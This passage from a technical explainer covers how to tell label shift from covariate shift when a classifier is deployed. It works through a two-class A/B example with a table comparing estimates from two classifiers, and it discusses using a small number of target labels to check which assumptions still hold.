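Conversely, corrections for other kinds of shift can fail when prevalence changes. UPA, the method in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, corrects for changes in how images are acquired and assumes prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Its developers advise against using it automatically when the cause of the shift is unknown.

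### Checking the label-shift assumption

A developer can start by comparing averaged confidence with an estimate corrected for label shift. If the two were close on the source but differ on the target, as in the A/B example (0.831 and 0.775), the choice of assumption matters, though the comparison doesn't show which assumption is right.

Unlabeled target data can sometimes rule out pure label shift. In the A/B example, under pure label shift, between 5% and 60% of examples have the reading "B", whatever the class mix. A share of 70% would therefore rule it out, but any share within the range fits some class mix. Scores with many levels allow a stricter test, because a single class mix has to reproduce the whole distribution of scores.

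Tasche's comparison of two classifiers, described earlier, tests only the label-shift assumption. Wu and Resnick suggest comparing two independent classifiers under both assumptions and preferring the assumption under which the classifiers agree. We can see how well this works by adding a second classifier to the A/B example. It labels 90% of A and 80% of B correctly, and within each class its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first classifier.

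| Estimated share of B | Label shift (true share 50%) | Covariate shift (true share 21.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class scores, first classifier | 50% | 50% |
| Within-class scores, second classifier | 50% | 21.6% |
| Stable curve, first classifier | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Stable curve, second classifier | 22.5% | 13.6% |

In the right-hand column, the top two rows differ by 28 points, which correctly rules out label shift. In the left-hand column, assuming a stable curve gives two estimates within a point of each other, but both are less than half the true share. Disagreement between estimates is therefore strong evidence against an assumption, while agreement is only weak evidence for it. Similarly, for the two versions of Perspective API, the sharp drop in the estimates from within-class scores is stronger evidence against label shift than the steadiness of the other estimates is for a stable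 curve.

González and colleagues say there is no general way to identify the type of shift reliably. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) proposes a framework for images that classifies a detected shift as a change in prevalence, in the inputs, or in both. Garg and colleagues proved that both kinds of shift can fit the same unlabelled data, so any method that identifies the type of shift without target labels needs assumptions.

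A few target labels can distinguish label shift from covariate shift when unlabelled data can't. In the A/B example, "A" predictions are right 70.4% of the time after the label shift and 95.5% of the time after the covariate shift. Among 30 randomly chosen "A" predictions, about 21 would therefore be correct after the label shift and 29 after the covariate shift. Telling the two apart by overall accuracy takes more labels, because the overall accuracies differ by only 5.6 points and an estimate from 200 random labels has a standard error of about 3 points.

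Wu and Resnick also recommend labelling a second sample, taken from the target, to see which properties have stayed stable. Choosing a sample by predicted label or score distorts the measured accuracy on each class. If a developer labelled 50 source examples with each reading in the A/B example, about 31 would belong to B, and the model would have labelled 29 of those correctly. Accuracy on B would seem to be 0.93 instead of 0.60. Weighting the examples by how common each reading is in the full data restores the 0.60, which the developer can compare with accuracy on B in the target.
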